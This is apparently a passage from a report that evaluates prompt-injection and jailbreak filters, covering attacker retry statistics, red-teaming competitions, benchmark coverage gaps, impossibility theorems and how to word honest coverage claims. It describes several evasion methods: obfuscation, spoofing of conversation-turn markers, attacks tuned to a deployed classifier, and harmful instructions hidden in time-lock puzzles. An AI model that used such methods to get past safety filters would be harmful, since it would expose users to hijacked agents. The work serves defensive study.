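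The model may still refuse an attack that the filter misses. If *s*ᵢ is the share of missed attacks with template *i* that achieve their aim, the attacker wants the template with the largest *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, which may not be the one the filter misses most often. If the model resists 95 percent of the rare attacks that reach it, the chance of success is 3 percent per try and about 9 percent in three tries.

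### What another try is worth

The 94 percent figure depends on the tries being independent. Suppose the filter always misses 60 percent of the rare templates and always catches the rest. An attacker who picks a different template at random for each try still has about a 94 percent chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who keeps using one random template has a 60 percent chance, however many times they try.

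In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much retrying helps an attacker against two small open models. They first sent each of 300 harmful requests once, in a benchmark's fixed wording. They then had another language model write up to ten prompts for each request, revising after each failure. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

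| Defence | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, up to ten tries | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder after the message | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Marking the message as data | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Ten independent tries with a 9.7 percent success rate would succeed on 64 percent of requests, and ten with a 4 percent rate would succeed on 34 percent. The actual figures for the strongest defence were 45 and 12 percent. Some requests are evidently much harder than others, so the formula for independent tries overstates how often repeated tries succeed.

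Defences with similar scores against fixed prompts can also have very different weaknesses. On Llama, the first two defences performed almost equally when the attacker had one try, but when it could try again, it beat one about twice as often as the other.

The attacker gained little from reading the model's replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, one fixed prompt per request succeeded on 33 requests with no defence and 11 with the strongest defence. When the attacker could try again but knew only that each try had failed, it succeeded on 70 and 41. When it could also read the replies, it succeeded on 72 and 48. Most of the gain over a fixed prompt therefore came from trying again, which requires no insight into the defence. A more capable attacker than the small model in this experiment might learn more from the replies.

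These defences mostly add instructions to the prompt, so they are not learned filters. But Bayoumi and colleagues first tried a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 produced 73 percent of the successful attacks on that design.

### A competition against live defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test with human attackers. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, which read them while summarising a user's inbox or answering a question about it. An attack succeeded if the email reached the model, escaped detection and made the assistant send a specified message to an outside address.

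The first phase combined two models, four inbox scenarios and five defences into 40 challenges. The first defence was a text classifier that Microsoft sells. The second, TaskTracker, was a probe that compared the model's activations before and after it read the emails. The third was a language model judge, the fourth marked the emails as data, and the fifth combined the other four. Entrants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They could not read the assistant's replies, but they learned which steps each email had passed and were not penalised for failed attempts.

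Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases. Fewer than 1 percent of submissions in the first phase succeeded. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19 percent of the submissions that a defence detected, but only 4 percent of those that escaped detection, so evading detection seems to have made attacks less effective. In the notation above, attacks with a high *m*ᵢ tended to have a low *s*ᵢ.

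The next table compares the three detectors. The team success rates are for attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the scenario where entrants had to steal a figure from another email. The average number of submissions covers all first-phase scenarios, but only teams that eventually succeeded. The last two columns give the share of attacks each detector caught when the organisers later reran it on submissions that had triggered the email tool.

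| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The judge caught almost every attack in the rerun, yet about a third of the teams that attempted this scenario eventually beat it. The very low average miss rate did not keep out people who could try hundreds of times, though it made them work much harder. The average attempt counts probably overstate what a typical successful team needed, because the counts varied enormously and a few teams with thousands of failures would raise the averages.

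Combining the defences worked better than using any one alone. Only 17 percent of teams beat the full combination in the same scenario, and nobody beat it on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase. However, the organisers changed several defences between phases, so the results do not show which change mattered.

Attacks from the second phase were harder for the original text classifier to detect but easier for the original version of TaskTracker. Attacks adapted to one filter are not necessarily harder for another to detect.

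### How the mix of techniques changed

Damianakis and Psounis compared how often each of their six classes appears in templates from the competition's first phase and in their curated templates. Many of the curated templates are near-identical ones from Agent Security Bench, so the table also gives approximate shares without them, calculated from the published percentages.

| Class | Curated | Curated, without Agent Security Bench | Competition |
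|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Competitors used obfuscation and structural spoofing far more often than benchmark writers did, whether or not the comparison includes Agent Security Bench. Excluding it removes much of the difference in social engineering. A filter trained on the curated templates would have seen few examples of the obfuscation that competitors preferred.

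Damianakis and Psounis attribute the change to attackers adapting to the defences, but the comparison cannot separate that cause from others. Every challenge in the competition had a defence, so nobody knows what the same people would have sent without one. The comparison also pools all the scenarios and defences. Some of the spoofing was probably meant to fool the assistant rather than the filter, since the top teams often imitated the markers between conversation turns to make their text look like a new request from the user. Most of the competition's templates failed, so the table shows what attackers tried more than what worked.

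Attacks outside competitions may use yet another mix of techniques. Of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, five used structural spoofing but only one used obfuscation, or two counting a documented variant. EchoLeak, one of the thirteen, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot worded to get past the deployed classifier. Thirteen incidents are too few to estimate a distribution, but EchoLeak shows that people outside competitions also write attacks for a particular filter.

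### Break rates and transfer between models

The 2026 competition in indirect prompt injection had no filters. Dziemian and colleagues found that, over many thousands of attempts, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On several models the count rose faster for a while, perhaps because someone had found an effective strategy and reused it.

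Success rates can differ widely between targets even when the overall rate is steady. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of its 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, and each attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30. The uneven spread of their actual attempts could explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

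Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of tries against the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible model in the rerun, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers who practise on a well-defended model may therefore find attacks that work on many models, while practising on a weak model may not help them against a strong one. Entrants could adapt attacks from one model to another during the competition, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

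Practising in private helps an attacker less if the attacks do not transfer to the target model. In the experiment with small models, Bayoumi and colleagues took each attack that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed it once against Llama with the same defence, and only 7 percent worked.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, came closer to measuring the worst case for filters. They attacked twelve published defences, including four filters, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

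### The cost of adapting

Most attackers probably do not adapt. Most accounts in the forum study shared a jailbreak only once, and people who plant injections on web pages probably rarely learn whether the injections worked. If 1 percent of attempts in the running example came from attackers who use only the templates that the filter handles badly, the overall miss rate would rise only from about 4 to 4.5 percent, so the average would still be a good guide to how many attacks get through.

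It may be a poor guide to harm. If each adaptive attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, that 1 percent of attempts causes about 94 percent of the damage from attacks that the filter misses. None of these studies measured whether people who probe filters also do more harm.

The operator can also respond to probing by closing an account the first time the filter detects an attack, but this is a strong deterrent only if the filter already does well on rare attacks. If the filter caught 99 percent of the rare attacks too, each account would give the attacker a 1 percent chance of success. The attacker would then need about 100 accounts on average for one success, and about 300 for a 95 percent chance of success. With the original filter, which caught only 40 percent of the rare attacks, the attacker would need fewer than two accounts on average.

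The policy can also close harmless users' accounts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and assuming false alarms are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one. Closing accounts only at the third detection would reduce that user's risk of losing the account to 8 percent, but it would also reduce the number of accounts the attacker needs to about 33.

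Some attackers have no account that the operator can close. An injection may arrive in an email from a stranger, and closing the recipient's account would punish the victim. An attacker can also download a public filter and test prompts on it privately, so the operator sees only the final attack. Operators can make such testing harder by keeping their filter private and limiting the number of tries.

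If each try takes effort *c* and tries are independent, a success takes an expected effort of *c*/(*m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ). A filter that lowers *m*ᵢ from 60 to 1 percent multiplies that effort by 60, which may discourage attackers with little to gain. But automation lowers *c*. Bayoumi and colleagues' attack with up to ten tries took about four minutes per request on a consumer graphics card. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections from a list of techniques that had worked in the competition. Without any revision, 90 of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on the stronger GPT-5.2.

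At the other extreme, Anthropic's 2026 filter had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers found something the filter missed in every test here, but the number of tries they needed ranged from a handful to many thousands.

### Impossibility results

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if certain cryptographic tools exist, building a better filter cannot remove the remaining gaps for some models.

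The main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, even for someone with many computers. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks harmless. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't have time to solve it. Such a filter can't reliably tell these prompts from ordinary ones, so it must either let the attacks through or block harmless prompts too. The proof requires harmless prompts to vary widely.

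The other theorems cover more powerful filters but add further conditions. In the table, "efficient" means a filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size.

| What no filter can do | Which filters | Special conditions | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the harmful prompts | Those much faster than the model | A specially constructed model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
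| Detect the harmful prompts | All efficient ones | The model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Detect the harmful prompts | All efficient ones | The attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists |
| Detect the harmful answers | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | A specially constructed model and standard of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

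A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it.

These theorems rule out a method that would produce a reliable filter for every possible model. They do not give a miss rate for any existing filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed models behave in contrived ways. Two of the theorems require the model to cooperate with the attacker. The results apply only to filters that cannot use the model's internals. They do not rule out a probe on activations, which can use the results of the model's own computation, but they do not show that such a probe would work.

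Several discoveries in 2026 could have undermined the assumptions. One was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a running time for 3-SAT of 2^O(*n*/√log *n*), only slightly below exponential.

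None of the four theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One-way functions require that no efficient algorithm can reverse them, and the new algorithm is far too slow to count as efficient. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a slightly weaker version of the hypothesis, which would rule out any running time of 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for a constant ε above zero, remains plausible. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) adds that the new algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

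Time-lock puzzles are in more doubt. The original 1996 design relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes, as used in RSA encryption. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. If these weaknesses make it easy to find the primes, a fast filter could open the original puzzle. The theorems would remain valid, but they would need a time-lock puzzle based on different mathematics.

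Public-key encryption has more alternatives, including systems built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic recently found a new attack on some lattices with extra structure, but it requires a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, points out that different systems rely on different mathematical problems, and that hash functions offer an alternative to lattices. Hash functions turn data into short fingerprints and are also the usual candidates for one-way functions.

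The two theorems about shared and public keys therefore still have plausible foundations. The two that use time-lock puzzles, including the main theorem, are less certain until we know whether the new weaknesses affect the original design.

### One layer or a security boundary

A security boundary is a control that designers trust to hold against any attacker, so the rest of the system can depend on it. A layer of defense only has to reduce the number of attacks that get through, because other controls limit the damage when it fails.

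Published positions on prompt injection strongly favour treating a filter as one layer of defence. Damianakis and Psounis count OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among those who think developers can contain the problem but not solve it. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it. Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited but useful, mainly for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

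Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, because judging its prompts and answers can require as much intelligence as producing them. Their theorems support the claim that such filters cannot guarantee safety, but do not show that a filter is useless against the attackers an operator actually faces.

Relying heavily on a filter is most justified against jailbreaks that seek a narrow range of forbidden information, such as those Anthropic's filters are meant to stop. Even there, one serious breach means that the filter is not strictly a boundary, but a developer could reasonably depend on it more than on a filter for prompt injections.

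Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. In the Qwen experiment, fixed prompts succeeded 20.3 percent of the time when the defense only marked the message as data, 18.3 percent when it used both changes to the prompt, and 9.7 percent when it also checked the answer. The check ran in a separate context, so the attacker could not use the prompt to influence it directly.

The email assistant could also require the user's approval before sending anything to a new address. An attacker who found a gap in the filter would then still have to persuade the user to approve the email.

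## What a benchmark score says about coverage

The fifth premise, that benchmarks draw their attacks from those already observed, is partly true by definition. It is less obvious how well a score on those attacks predicts performance on later ones. Vendors and journalists often turn scores into coverage claims, saying that a defence stops a given share of attacks. Such a claim has no clear meaning until someone specifies the set of attacks from which the share is calculated.

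### Five meanings of "blocks 99 percent of attacks"

A claim about coverage could refer to prompts on a list, attacks in past traffic, templates, techniques, or attempts by people trying to get past the filter. Suppose an operator's records contain 10,000 attacks that use 200 templates, and each template is built with one of ten techniques. Suppose also that the filter blocks either all the attacks that use a given template or none of them.

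| Templates | Number | Attacks | Templates missed | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, using four familiar techniques | 20 | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, using the same four techniques | 100 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Rare, using the other six techniques | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 10,000 | 90 | 100 |

The share that this filter blocks depends enormously on what the operator counts.

| Share of what | Calculation | Blocked |
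|---|---|---|
| A benchmark of 1,000 prompts using the 20 common templates | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100% |
| Past traffic | 9,900 / 10,000 | 99% |
| Templates | 110 / 200 | 55% |
| Techniques for which the filter blocks most templates | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| The first 100 attempts by someone looking for a gap | 1.2 / 100 | about 1% |

The last row assumes that the attacker tries templates at random until one gets through and then keeps using it. Each try has a 45 percent chance of getting through, so the attacker fails an average of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2, times first. The operator could truthfully advertise 99 percent, but the figure would badly mislead a customer worried about targeted attacks.

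Real scores vary in the same way. In the competition with 13 models, 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran selected attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time in a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The settings may have differed too, but much of the ninefold difference probably comes from how the testers selected the attacks.

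### No misses in *n* tests

Suppose a filter blocks all *n* attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the attacks are independent draws, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n*, which is almost exactly 3/*n*. By this result, known as the rule of three, a filter that misses nothing in *n* tests has a miss rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 tests without a miss, the limit is 0.3 percent. A claim of 99 percent coverage requires about 300 tests without a miss, and a claim of 99.9 percent requires about 3,000.

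The rule accounts only for random sampling error. It holds for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a random sample of last month's traffic gives a limit for last month's traffic. If a benchmark's attacks were chosen by hand, the limit may not apply to any wider population.

Near-copies make the limit look much tighter than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, made by inserting 100 requests into each of ten templates. If the filter's decision depends only on the template, the benchmark amounts to ten tests. Solving the equation with *n* = 10 gives a limit of 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

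Usually the request matters a little, so the truth lies somewhere between ten tests and 1,000. Survey statisticians use the formula

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of copies per template and ρ is the correlation between the filter's results on copies of the same template. With *k* = 100, the 1,000 prompts are worth 10 independent tests if ρ is 1, about 20 if ρ is 0.5, and about 92 if ρ is 0.1. A perfect score gives no way to estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. A cautious tester would therefore count templates.

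Agent Security Bench combines five wrappers with 400 tool names to make 2,000 templates. If a filter caught all 2,000, the rule of three would suggest a miss rate below 0.15 percent. But if only the wrapper mattered, the test would have just five independent samples, and the miss rate could be as high as 45 percent.

### Which attacks benchmarks include

A benchmark may also leave out entire classes of attack. For each benchmark, Damianakis and Psounis calculated the percentage of templates that use each of their six attack classes. They counted a class as covered if at least 5 percent of the templates used it. The first four benchmarks in the table test AI agents, and researchers commonly use them to evaluate defences.

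| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100% | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100% | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
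| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92% | 13% | 18% | 27% | 26% | 14% | 6 |

None of the four agent benchmarks contains a template that uses scenario framing, such as role-play, so a filter could miss every attack of that class and still get a perfect score on all four. Even covered classes can have very few examples. Obfuscation, for instance, appears in only three AgentDojo templates and one AgentDyn template.

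Only CyberSecEval and a set of 20 templates from an early study cover all six classes with injections. Agent-SafetyBench also appears to cover all six, but 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks.

These gaps might matter little if real attackers also kept to a few classes. Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen disclosed incidents, none of which used more than three classes and only two of which used scenario framing. Many of the attacks depended mainly on how the text reached the model, for example inside a hidden comment, which a count of classes does not record. But thirteen incidents is a small sample, and entrants in the email competition relied heavily on obfuscation, which the agent benchmarks barely test.

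### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the scores of released filters on published and new prompts. The published set had 1,300 prompts from existing datasets. Young wrote another 145 for the study, ten of them harmless. The largest groups of new prompts presented harmful requests as research (47 prompts) or as business matters (28).

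Young tested ten filters and reports the change in accuracy for nine. All nine did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. However, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, so a filter that blocked hardly anything could still classify many of the public prompts correctly. The last two columns of the table remove this effect, using estimates calculated from Young's totals. The estimates assume that each filter was as accurate on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

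| Filter | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the reported drop of 26 points shrinks to about 3, which could easily be chance. The three filters with the highest public scores still have very large drops. A buyer who chose Qwen3Guard for its public score would catch fewer of the new harmful prompts than one who chose Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, although Granite Guardian also blocks far more harmless prompts.

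Young chose styles that seemed likely to succeed, so the new set is not a sample of future attacks. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Some of the prompts are hard to recognise as attacks. One of Young's examples is just a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a filter that lets it through may be right. The results show that a high score on openly harmful public prompts may not carry over to requests in professional language, but they don't measure how often attackers send such requests.

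### Ageing and leakage

Young suspects that some filters had been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the difference in style could also explain the drops. Liu found this kind of leakage with PIGuard and the BIPIA benchmark. A leaked benchmark can show whether a filter has learned its training examples, but not whether it can recognise other attacks.

Keeping the attacks secret prevents some leakage, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Shire and Kim point out that the published scores of two released detectors come from private test sets, so nobody else can verify them. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on a closed model, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. This helps companies fix weaknesses, but a company could also train a model on attacks from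 a benchmark that later scores it.

Benchmarks also go out of date as defences improve and attackers change methods. Anthropic no longer reports one injection benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report of the model's test results published in July 2026. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, uses attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. In its first edition, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5.

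By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The chance of success against the same model had risen to 4.8 percent, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The newer attacks may not explain the whole increase, because in the September test Anthropic's safety classifiers could also divert some requests to an older model, as they do in its products.

In the September card, Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. One version succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 percent on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trains on the scenarios used in the test. Still, the first figure alone would not have shown how much the success rate depended on the attacker's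 training.

### Three published claims

The first claim is Anthropic's report that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies to one product, Claude Cowork, in auto mode, which combines a filter on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With neither safeguard, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

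By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3 percent. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower that upper limit to 0.23 percent, but ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests. Anthropic also selected the scenarios, so neither limit necessarily applies to attacks on the open web.

The July card called this test adaptive. But according to the September card, testers developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. If the July test worked the same way, it shows that these attacks failed against Opus 5 in auto mode. It doesn't show whether attacks adapted to Opus 5 would also fail. In the September test, which used a revised set of 110 scenarios, the attacks did beat Fable 5.1 in 10 scenarios when its safeguards were off.

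Anthropic also states that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model to date on the IPI benchmark, where an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of success. The same document reports that the newer version of Shade succeeded in 56.87 percent of its attempts at the coding scenarios. With the injection filter on, Shade succeeded in 12.80 percent of its attempts, but still at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. This test left out the check on the agent's actions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, adds by default. Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can give "a false sense of security".

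A score reported for one model can include another model's answers. When Fable 5.1 was tested without the injection filter, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier diverted about 64 percent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three would put the upper limit on Fable 5.1's attack success rate at about 0.1 percent, but it assumes a random sample, and the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious. Customers use the whole system, so its overall attack success rate is more relevant to them than the model's own.

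OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depend strongly on the type of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the model failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker and 3.77 percent of indirect ones. There is therefore some support both for saying that the model resists 99.95 percent of prompt injections and for saying that it resists 96 percent. TechRepublic notes that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

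Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests, where attacks succeeded against them 3.32 and 2.94 percent of the time, respectively. The order reversed on the first edition of the IPI benchmark, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. A customer looking for the most robust of the three would pick Luna based on OpenAI's tests and Sol based on the IPI benchmark.

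### What static benchmarks are good for

A low score on a static benchmark is much more informative than a high one. If a filter misses attacks that anyone can download, attackers don't need to invent new ones. In Young's test, which used no adaptive attacks, a community version of Llama Guard caught only 4.5 percent of the harmful prompts, which is reason enough not to rely on it. Two other filters sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of classifying the request.

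Fixed tests also make comparisons fair, because every filter receives the same prompts, whereas an adaptive attacker may have been luckier or tried harder against one of them. Shire and Kim froze their test sets and published checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed, so other researchers can repeat the test exactly and a developer can check whether an update has made a filter worse.

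A static benchmark with enough variety can also show where a filter is weak. One of Shire and Kim's filters caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5 percent of attacks in text about computer code. Another blocked 25.2 percent of harmless legal prompts. A single average would have hidden both problems. Running a filter on a fixed list also takes little money or expertise, so operators can do it after every update and save human testers for filters that pass.

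### Better designs

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report the share of templates in each class. This is easy to do and makes missing classes obvious, but it does not show whether the templates within a class are varied, so they also ask for several distinct templates per class and for attacks from people who faced a live defence. Reporting the filter's miss rate and the number of distinct templates for each class would be even more useful.

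Evaluators can test whether a filter recognises unfamiliar attacks by withholding whole families of related attacks from its training data. Shire and Kim kept prompts derived from the same original on one side of the split, so that the filter never trained on a rewording of a test prompt. Fomin's scores were much lower on withheld datasets, which shows how much this choice can matter. Outside testers of a released filter cannot use this method because they do not control the training data. They could instead use attacks written after the filter's release, though these might still closely resemble old ones.

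Reporting success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts accounts for attackers who try again. In the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7 percent after one attempt to 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

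Attack success has to be measured separately for each setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 percent.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. This is the best of these remedies for ageing, but it makes scores from different editions hard to compare. The models that entrants attacked are also at a disadvantage, because those attacks work especially well on them. Anthropic now reports indirect prompt injection scores only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Running a few unchanged older models in every edition would help researchers tell whether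 worse scores come from harder attacks or weaker defences.

The Good–Turing method estimates the share of further attacks that will use new templates from the number of templates seen only once. If 160 of the 200 templates in the invented records appear only once, the estimate is 160 / 10,000, or 1.6 percent. If the filter still blocks 99 percent of attacks that use known templates, its miss rate on further attacks should be between about 1.0 percent, if it catches all the new templates, and 2.6 percent, if it misses them all. This range is useful for ordinary traffic from the same source, but the operator also needs tests by people who look for gaps in the filter.

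### Wording an honest claim

For the invented filter, an operator who had also hired testers might write:

> Version 3 of this filter blocked 99 percent of 10,000 attacks sent to our chatbot between July and September 2026, with its threshold set to block 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. We sampled conversations at random, and reviewers labelled the attacks without knowing the filter's decisions. We grouped the attacks into 200 templates by word overlap, and the filter blocked 55 percent of these templates. It blocked most templates for four of the ten techniques we identified and none for the other six. We estimate that 1.6 percent of further attacks from the same source would use templates missing from our sample. Of 20 paid testers who knew about the filter, 9 got past it on their first attempt and all 20 within ten attempts. We did not test attacks hidden in emails or web pages, or attacks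 in languages other than English. These results describe only the filter, not the model behind it. We will repeat the tests in January 2027.
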